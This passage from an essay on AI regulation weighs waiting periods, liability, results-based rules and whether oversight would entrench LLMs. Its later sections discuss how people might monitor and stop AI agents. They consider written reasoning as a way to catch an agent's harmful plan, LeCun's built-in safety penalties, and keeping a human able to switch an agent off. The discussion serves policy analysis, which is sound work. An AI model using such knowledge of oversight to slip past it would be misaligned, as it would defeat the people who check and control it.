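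| Waiting period | Partly | The measure of "significantly greater capabilities" |
| Capability thresholds | Partly | The measure, and which companies count as "frontier" |

The word "frontier" could cause the most trouble, because a new paradigm might come from a company that no regulator regards as a leader. Its systems might do badly on every test designed for LLMs until shortly before they overtake LLMs. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI would not see that company's work. The law would need a way to cover a newcomer quickly, perhaps based on its systems' results on a broad set of tasks.

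The waiting period could delay a successor if AI systems help to invent it, but probably not by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that AI far beyond human ability would arrive about four months later with a 60-day wait, and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's organisation, so their agreement adds little support to either. A delay of this size would make little difference to a hospital that has to follow patients for a year.

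Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and evaluators but thinks the plan does too little. He would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. A long pause would also keep hospitals and banks on today's LLMs, so they would need today's checks for longer.

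Amodei also wants companies to remain liable when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and adds that liability alone doesn't give companies strong enough incentives. Courts could apply this rule without defining an LLM, but they may struggle to decide what counts as reasonable care with a design that nobody has used before. A bank's own logs and test results would then be important evidence.

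These proposals may not become law soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

### Could oversight delay better systems?

Optimists can object that heavy oversight would entrench the technology it was meant to control. A company with thousands of lawyers can afford an approval process, while a start-up with a promising new design may run out of money. A hospital that has trained 200 people to find LLM errors has a reason to keep using LLMs. Rules can also turn a feature of today's technology into a requirement. If the law demanded a written chain of reasoning, developers whose system worked better without one would have to add it or abandon the system. In each case, people would suffer from errors that a better design could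 have prevented.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Europe's AI Act already overregulates high-risk systems. She considers the 2026 amendment "more cosmetic than real" because it gave the authorities more time without fixing the overregulation.

The objection is strong against rules that prescribe a design but weaker against rules based on measured results. In the example of the $12 review, the bank has a reason to buy a successor proven to fail in fewer than 1 in 2,500 cases, because it would no longer have to review every case. An unknown company can also use the cases people reviewed while using LLMs as tests to show that its system is better. Without those tests, the bank might stay with the supplier it knows.

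A rule based on results can still burden newcomers. If the required tests cost $2 million, AMI could easily afford them, but a start-up with $5 million would have to spend 40% of its money. Governments could reduce this burden by paying for shared tests, which would also serve RAND's aim of building expertise that outlasts any one design. They could also make rules expire on a set date unless legislators renew them, so that requirements written for LLMs don't stay in force by accident.

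Written reasoning is a harder case because requiring it could exclude a better design, but dropping the requirement could remove one of the few ways to catch an LLM agent before it does damage. As a compromise, regulators could require developers to show that people can detect and stop certain kinds of harmful plan, and let developers choose the method. LLM developers could rely on written reasoning, and JEPA developers could try turning a plan's predicted results into pictures. Regulators would then have to judge whether an unfamiliar method works, which is harder than checking that a chain of reasoning exists.

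LeCun would rather build safety into the new design than rely on checks around an unsafe one. His proposed agent would reject plans that incur heavy safety penalties. This has an advantage over human review, because a person can't inspect every movement of a robot arm, and reviewing an action's result may be too late to prevent the harm.

If such penalties worked, they would lower the failure rate, and the bank's calculation would fully reflect that. But the designers could forget a penalty, as the hospital in the paracetamol example forgot the daily limit, and the penalties work only if the agent's predictions are right. With built-in safety, people might therefore check fewer individual actions and spend more time testing the predictions and penalties, but they would still need someone with the authority to switch the agent off.
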